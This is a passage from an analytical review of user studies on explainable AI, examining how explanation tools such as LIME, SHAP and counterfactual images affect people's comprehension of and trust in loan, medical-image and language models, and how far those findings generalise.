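LIME's display gave the highest comprehension scores of the six in the loan study, but LIME was among the worst in an earlier experiment with medical images. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed 118 people, nearly all without medical experience, chest X-rays that a model had classified as healthy or as showing pneumonia. One group saw LIME's explanation, which highlighted the five patches of the image that most influenced the classification. A second group saw a heatmap from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a neural network's output back to individual pixels. The third group saw counterfactual images, which altered the X-ray, mainly by making the lungs cloudier or clearer, until the model classified it differently.

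Participants who saw counterfactual images predicted the model's verdicts on 12 X-rays far better than those who saw LIME (d = 1.55) or LRP (d = 1.47) explanations. The model judged lungs by how cloudy they were, but highlighting shows only which areas affected the verdict, not which feature of those areas mattered. Some participants who saw highlighted areas concluded that the model relied on the abdomen, the spine or the armpits.

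The counterfactual group also trusted the model more than the LRP group did (d = 0.58). Here, the display that taught people more produced more trust, the opposite of what happened in the loan study. This may be because the counterfactual images showed the model using a sensible sign of pneumonia, whereas the loan displays showed the loan model penalising women. But the higher trust was not necessarily deserved, because the researchers had chosen the X-rays so that the model was wrong about half of them.

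Mertes and colleagues write that LIME users trusted the model about as much as the counterfactual group did, despite understanding it much less, and suggest that this trust may not have been justified. But the statistics for this comparison are inconsistent, because the paper gives p = 0.07 with t = −0.29, and a t that close to zero would give a p above 0.7. If the p-value is right, LIME users trusted the model roughly half a standard deviation less than the counterfactual group, and the experiment was too small to establish the difference, but if the t is right, the two groups' trust was almost identical. The overall test of trust across the three groups (F = 3.89) is compatible with either.

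LIME explanations were a bar chart with a table of numbers in the loan study and a set of green patches in the X-ray study. A finding about one format is therefore weak evidence about the other, even though both are called LIME.

### More participants cannot replace more tools

Researchers who want to draw conclusions about explanation tools in general need to consider their sample of tools as well as their sample of people. Recruiting more people gives a more precise average for each tool in the study but provides no information about the tools left out. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark raised this problem for studies of language in which researchers tested many people on a few words and drew conclusions about words in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny made a similar case for social psychology in 2012.

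Suppose researchers compare trust in two kinds of display, for example with and without printed numbers. They test k tools of each kind, with n people per tool. Let T be the standard deviation of the true average trust among tools of the same kind, and P the standard deviation among people who see the same tool. The standard error of the difference between the two kinds is

√[2 × (T²/k + P²/(kn))]

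Increasing n shrinks only the second term. The table shows what happens if T is 3 points and P is 20.

| Tools of each kind | People per tool | People in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 450 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7,500 | 45,000 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 25 | 450 | 2.4 |

Tripling the number of tools with the same number of participants is slightly better than recruiting a hundred times as many people. An analysis that ignores variation between tools would give the 45,000-person study a standard error of about 0.2, which would make almost any difference look certain.

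The same reasoning applies to the written explanations in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. Truss and colleagues treated their seven charts as fixed, so their confidence intervals describe the gain for those charts, not charts in general. Still, the text raised average felt understanding and trust for all seven, which is some reason to expect a gain on other charts. If the text were equally likely to raise or lower felt understanding on any given chart, the chance of seven gains out of seven would be 1 in 128. Leaving out any one chart also made little difference to the average gain, which stayed between 0.32 and 0.38 points for felt understanding and between 0.23 and 0.28 for trust.

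The study cannot show which explanation methods benefit most from added text, because it tested each method only in particular scenarios. It used LIME only in the heart attack scenario, for example, and partial dependence plots only in the bike rental one. Adding text raised felt understanding by between 0.19 points, for highlighted words in a biography, and 0.53 points, for a heatmap of a circuit board. This variation could be due to the method, the subject, the quality of the text or chance. To separate the effect of the method from that of the subject, the researchers would have had to explain the same model with several methods, and repeat this for several models.

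### Six displays that behave like two

In the loan study, people with higher comprehension tended to have lower trust (a correlation of −0.28). This does not directly show that tools which explain a model better produce less trust, because the study tested only six displays, and each counts as one observation for that question.

Kaufman and colleagues do not report a correlation across displays, so we calculated it from the six pairs of averages. It is about −0.76, which looks much stronger than −0.28. But with six observations, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.97 to 0.14. The six observations are also not fully independent, since two of the displays are SHAP plots of the same numbers.

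The correlation also depends almost entirely on how Anchors and Ceteris-Paribus profiles differ from the four displays that state how much each feature counted. Among those four, the correlation is −0.04. Four averages are far too few to rule out a real relationship, but they provide no evidence that better-understood displays of this kind lower trust.

Perceived bias is much more closely correlated with trust across displays. By the same calculation, the correlation is −0.96 for all six displays and −0.85 for the four with explicit values. This fits the idea that people respond to how biased a display makes the model look. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because the two scores were also strongly correlated among individuals, so chance alone would tend to produce a strong negative correlation between the averages.

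A better check would be to calculate the correlation between comprehension and trust separately for each display. If the true correlation is −0.28 for every display, estimates from 73 people should mostly fall between −0.48 and −0.05. Near-zero or positive correlations for several displays would suggest that the link depends on the tool. Kaufman and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could do this without running a new study.

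### Does the loan study generalise beyond existing tools?

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* bases its case for generality on design features rather than the number of tools. Kaufman and colleagues examined 26 displays from 20 explanation tools and described each by 27 yes-or-no design features, such as whether colour shows the direction of an influence. They then altered some of these features experimentally. If printing numbers changes comprehension and trust, the result should apply to any display with printed numbers, including future ones.

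This is a better strategy than comparing whole tools, which differ in many ways at once. The SHAP force plot, for instance, was the only display in the study that used horizontal position to show how much a feature mattered. If people trusted the model less with that plot, the cause could be the position, the single bar, or the colours, which some participants found counterintuitive. With six displays and 27 features, no analysis of the averages could separate these causes.

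The experiments with altered displays only partly separate the effects of individual display features. The researchers added numbers only to Ceteris-Paribus profiles, and by their own description this made the model's output and the direction and size of each influence explicit. The redesign meant to change perceived bias altered several features at once, so there is no way to tell which change mattered. The strongest evidence that the findings extend beyond existing tools is that people trusted the fairer model more even though the display in that experiment was not an existing product.

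All the experiments also used the same dataset, the same five features and the same seven scenarios. The scenario with the matched man and woman made the bias visible with any display. A customer who sees only the explanation of her own refusal has no such comparison, so she would depend much more on what the tool shows. Differences between tools could therefore be larger in ordinary use than in the study.

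Kaufman and colleagues left out tools that explain only in text, tools that explain a model's overall behaviour, and tools for images. In the QCancer study, text improved the public's sense of understanding. People who saw different explanations of the same X-ray model also differed greatly in how well they could predict it. The results might well be different, therefore, for the omitted tools.

People seem to lose trust in a loan model when a display of feature contributions makes it look biased, and this probably holds for new displays of the same kind. The evidence is much too narrow to conclude that any tool that helps people understand a biased model will reduce their trust in it.

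A study could test the broader claim by using a biased model for which SHAP and Occlusion-1 give different explanations, like the one that refuses applicants for either their sex or their occupation. Each participant would see an explanation from one method, as either a chart or text. If trust depends on what the tool reveals, people should trust the model less when they see SHAP's explanation in either format, because Occlusion-1 makes sex look unimportant. If the format matters more, trust should differ more between chart and text than between the two methods. Researchers would need to repeat this with several models and several versions of each display, or the result would again depend on a few examples.

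## Do the findings hold for other people, tasks and models?

A bank that wants to know how its customers would react to explanations of its loan model usually has to rely on an experiment with other people and another model. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can apply a causal effect found in one setting to another, and how they should adjust it.

### Carrying an effect to another setting

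In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the same treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If age changes the effect, the Los Angeles average will be wrong for New York. But if the trial measured the effect at each age, researchers can weight those effects by the ages of New Yorkers:

effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

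This works only if people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to draw a diagram of causes and mark every variable that might work differently in the new population. Leaving a variable unmarked is then an explicit assumption that it works the same way in both populations, which other people can challenge.

Their second example shows why researchers need to know what changes the effect. Suppose the trial recorded language skills, which depend on age but do not affect the treatment or its outcome. If New Yorkers score differently only because they learn language younger, the Los Angeles average is already correct for New York, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. If they score differently because they are older, the average needs adjusting, but researchers cannot tell from the skill scores alone which explanation is true.

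Accuracy could also be a misleading measure of quality for explained models. Kaufman and colleagues' biased loan model was slightly more accurate than their fairer one. If people lose trust because they notice discrimination, they would lose more trust in the biased model, but a bank that ranked its models by accuracy would expect them to lose more in the fairer one.

Understanding the model may also change some of the variables that matter, such as perceived bias. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the weights must then describe the new population after the treatment. The bank would need to know how many of its customers would see bias once they understood the model, and that may be far more than the number who suspect it now.

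### How the mix of models changes the average

Suppose that one standard deviation of extra comprehension lowers trust in flawed models by 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the estimate from the loan experiments, and raises trust in sound ones by 0.2. The second number is invented, because Kaufman and colleagues did not vary how well people understood the fair model. If a share s of the models is sound, the average effect is

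0.2 × s − 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.6 × s − 0.4

| Share of sound models | Average effect of comprehension on trust |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.40 |
| 50% | −0.10 |
| 67% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

A team that studied mostly flawed models would report that understanding reduces trust, while a team that studied mostly sound ones would report that it builds trust, and both could be right about their own models. A team with two sound models for every flawed one would find no average effect, even though understanding changed trust in every model. Readers can't work out the separate effects for sound and flawed models from the average alone, but if they knew both effects, they could calculate the average for any mix.

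### Which people gain from an explanation

To adjust for differences between people, researchers need to know the effect for each kind of person. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports some of these effects for written explanations added to charts. On average, the text raised felt understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points. Participants also stated how often they used explanation tools, and with each step up this scale, the gain was 0.16 points smaller for felt understanding and 0.13 points smaller for trust. If the trend is a straight line, both gains would almost vanish for someone two steps above the average user. A company whose analysts use SHAP every day should therefore expect much smaller gains from added text than these averages.

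By contrast, people who used AI more often gained more trust from the text, by 0.19 points for each step up in frequency of use. People with higher degrees also gained more trust, but their feeling of understanding didn't rise any more than other people's.

The p-values for these comparisons are probably too low. Each participant rated seven charts, and the tests did not account for some people responding more strongly to the text than others on all seven. When Truss and colleagues accounted for this in their main analysis, the confidence intervals became about 60% wider. If the comparisons between people need the same correction, the difference by use of explanation tools remains convincing (p ≈ 0.006), but the difference by AI use becomes borderline (p ≈ 0.05) and the difference by education could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13).

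Even the convincing difference might have little to do with experience. Frequent users of explanation tools rated their understanding higher to begin with, so their ratings had less room to rise on a five-point scale. Surprisingly, 59% of participants also said they used such tools at least weekly, even though the researchers had excluded people with doctorates to avoid specialists. Some may have counted any chatbot that gives reasons for its answers.

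Reeder, Jensen and Ball (2023), in *Evaluating Explainable AI (XAI) in Terms of User Gender and Educational Background*, asked whether men and women react differently to explanations. Their 60 participants saw 25 cookie recipes that a system had supposedly recommended to a man called Steve. Each recipe came with a simple text, a technical text and a word cloud explaining the choice, and participants then rated how much they trusted and understood the system. Women with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics trusted the system more than men with such a background did, while men and women without one trusted it about equally.

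This is weak evidence. With only 15 people for each combination of gender and background, the study could reliably detect a difference between the two gender gaps only if it was at least about one and a half standard deviations. Two of the reported p-values fit an analysis that treated the 1,500 ratings from 60 people as independent. Other p-values do not match the test statistics reported with them. Reeder and colleagues nevertheless write that "the results most likely generalize to all XAI".

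### Who takes part in the studies

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. Of these, 68% drew at least one conclusion about users, people or humans in general, and 88% did not justify their sample size. The intended users were only laypeople in 69% of the studies and only subject experts, such as doctors or lawyers, in 6%. Most of the studies of laypeople did not report asking participants about their technical background, which can affect how people respond to explanations.

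In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) examined where the participants in 206 studies came from. Almost half of the studies did not report a country or region. Of the 107 that did, 81% sampled only Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and 8% sampled only other countries.

They apply a strict standard, counting a whole paper as overgeneralising if it contains one sweeping sentence. One of their examples comes from the admissions study, where Cheng and colleagues say that people do not fully trust algorithms even when they understand better how the algorithms work. Changing "people" to "our participants" would make the sentence more accurate, but readers still would not know whether the result holds elsewhere. By Pearl and Bareinboim's reasoning, a narrow sample matters only if it differs from other groups in a way that changes the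 effect.

The findings might not hold across cultures. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs and character, while people in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China refer more to social roles and circumstances. Explanation tools mostly describe what happens inside a model, so Peters and Carman suggest that people in those four countries may find them less satisfactory and less trustworthy. This is still a hypothesis, because none of the 206 studies compared how people respond to the two kinds of explanation, and people may not explain software the way they explain one another. In Rehman's 2026 survey in South Korea, people who reported more understanding also reported more trust, as is usually the case in self-ratings. The survey had no comparison group from another country, so it can't show whether the link is stronger or weaker in South Korea.

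There is a more direct reason to expect the findings to depend on expertise. A radiologist knows not to look for pneumonia in the spine, so a heatmap that highlights the spine gives her a reason to distrust the model, while a layperson may see nothing wrong. In the cancer-risk study, even medical students and the public rated the same charts somewhat differently. The two studies of experts that Truss and colleagues cite measured performance instead of trust. In one, heatmaps helped experts get better at detecting manufacturing defects and reading medical images. In the other, explanations written by a language model made radiology diagnoses more accurate. We can't infer from either result how trust changed, because an explanation that exposes a model's mistakes could improve an expert's work while lowering her trust.

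### Good and bad models

An early experiment varied both the model and the explanation, so it can show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) used three classifiers that labelled tweets as offensive or inoffensive, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. Participants first labelled 15 tweets themselves, then saw the same tweets with one classifier's labels. Depending on the condition, the tweets had the words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, random words highlighted or no highlighting.

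The researchers checked whether the first kind of highlighting was faithful by giving each classifier only the four highlighted words. Each classifier chose the same label as it did for the full tweet at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% when given four random words. The table shows average trust followed by average felt understanding, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlighting | Random highlighting | No highlighting |
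|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 / 3.9 | 2.7 / 3.7 | 3.0 / 4.1 |
| 76% | 2.6 / 3.8 | 2.2 / 2.9 | 2.6 / 3.7 |
| 3% | 1.9 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.9 |

Trust depended mainly on the classifier's accuracy. Average trust was lower with faithful highlighting than with no highlighting, by 0.3 points for the best classifier and 0.1 points for the worst. Better-calibrated trust would show the opposite pattern, but with about 32 people per group, chance could easily explain the difference between the two effects.

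Felt understanding and trust rose and fell together, with a correlation of about 0.97 across the nine pairs of averages. The worst classifier always gave the opposite label to the best one, so anyone who noticed this could have predicted it just as well, and almost perfectly. But participants rated it the hardest to understand. They seem to have felt they understood a classifier when they agreed with it. Differences in quality between the systems people chose could therefore have strengthened the link between felt understanding and trust in Rehman's survey.

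Bad explanations can also lower both trust and felt understanding. In Reeder and colleagues' study, five recipes came with explanations that belonged to other recipes. The recommendations were still suitable, but the average ratings for trust and felt understanding dropped for all five.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had the same people judge both accurate and inaccurate advice. The 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for an office job in insurance and finance, saw an AI's score for each applicant's suitability and gave their own. Three of the AI's scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected each score. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one case, the chart showed an above-average final grade counting strongly against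 the applicant, so participants could have spotted the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV.

The charts raised people's sense of understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, but seeing them had almost no correlation with stated trust, whether the AI's scores were accurate (−0.05) or inaccurate (−0.01). The charts did affect behaviour, because people who saw one stayed about a third of a standard deviation closer to the AI's score when it was wrong, though the chart made little difference when the score was right.

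The paper gives p < 0.001 for this contrast between accurate and inaccurate scores, but the reported test statistic (F = 7.40) corresponds to p ≈ 0.007. The analysis was also exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. The 88 participants with experience selecting applicants did not respond significantly differently from the others, though the study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

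Participants noticed that something was wrong, as they trusted the AI less after inaccurate scores (2.53 against 2.97). They could spot the inaccuracy from the CVs alone, and the charts didn't help, even though they showed the AI's faulty reasoning. In the loan study, the matched man and woman made the flaw hard to miss, whereas Hunsicker and colleagues' participants had to check five bars against a CV. How easily people can see a flaw may therefore matter more than its size when they decide how far to trust an explained model.

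### Tasks that users can check

How easily people can see a flaw also depends on the task. Most people can judge whether a tweet is offensive, and Papenmeier and colleagues' participants had judged tweets themselves minutes earlier. Without highlighting, they trusted the best classifier a point more than the worst.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave people in the United States a harder task. Participants read a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions, each with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the exam questions, they could also replace the model's answer with their own. When they did, they were right 33% of the time, while the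 model had been right on 39% of those questions.

Truss and colleagues detected no difference in the effect of their texts across seven scenarios, from bike rentals to heart attacks (p = 0.43 for felt understanding and 0.50 for trust). The scenarios differed more in subject than in task. In all of them, participants rated a chart, made no decision with it and lost nothing if the model was wrong, so the results may not apply to a customer waiting to hear about her own loan.

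### Written answers from language models

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and longer reasons make people more confident in those answers. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and with statements that gave only the model's confidence level. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with only a confidence statement, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with confidence statements. The models dated from 2022 to 2024 and made more mistakes than current ones do, but the effect of length comes from how readers respond and may well persist.

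When the researchers looked only at answers whose wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated this confidence from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links to sources separately. They gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional language model called Theta. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

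| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although 189 participants never clicked a link.

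Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83% of the time when it was consistent. However, Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

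Neither study measured how well people understood the language model. Participants judged particular answers but were not asked to predict how the model would answer a new question. The results are about confidence and reliance, and cannot show whether understanding a language model raises or lowers trust in it.

Such text also may not teach people much about the model. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean reasons why an answer is correct, which may not be the reasons the model gave it. For each question, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced reasons for both. Because the researchers had chosen the answers, these explanations could not be a record of how ChatGPT had arrived at them.

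A feature chart can mislead too, but tools such as SHAP calculate its numbers from how the model responds when its inputs change. Researchers can therefore check the chart against the model, as Papenmeier and colleagues did when they gave their classifiers only the highlighted words. Written reasons need a comparable test, such as changing a fact that the text cites as decisive and seeing whether the answer changes. The texts in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* are easier to check than a language model's account of its own answer, because readers can look at the chart each text describes.

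Someone who reads a good answer about Brazil may learn a lot about the country without learning when the model makes mistakes. She can be justified in trusting that answer if its argument holds up, but one good answer gives her little reason to trust the next. The step-by-step working that language models show for a mathematics question has the same problem. A reader can check that each step follows from the last, but valid steps do not prove that the model used them to reach its answer.

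A forward simulation test would show whether people learn anything about the model itself. Participants could read 20 of its answers, with or without the reasons, and then predict which new questions it will answer correctly. Testing a strong and a weak model would also show whether the people who predict best trust the strong one more and the weak one less.
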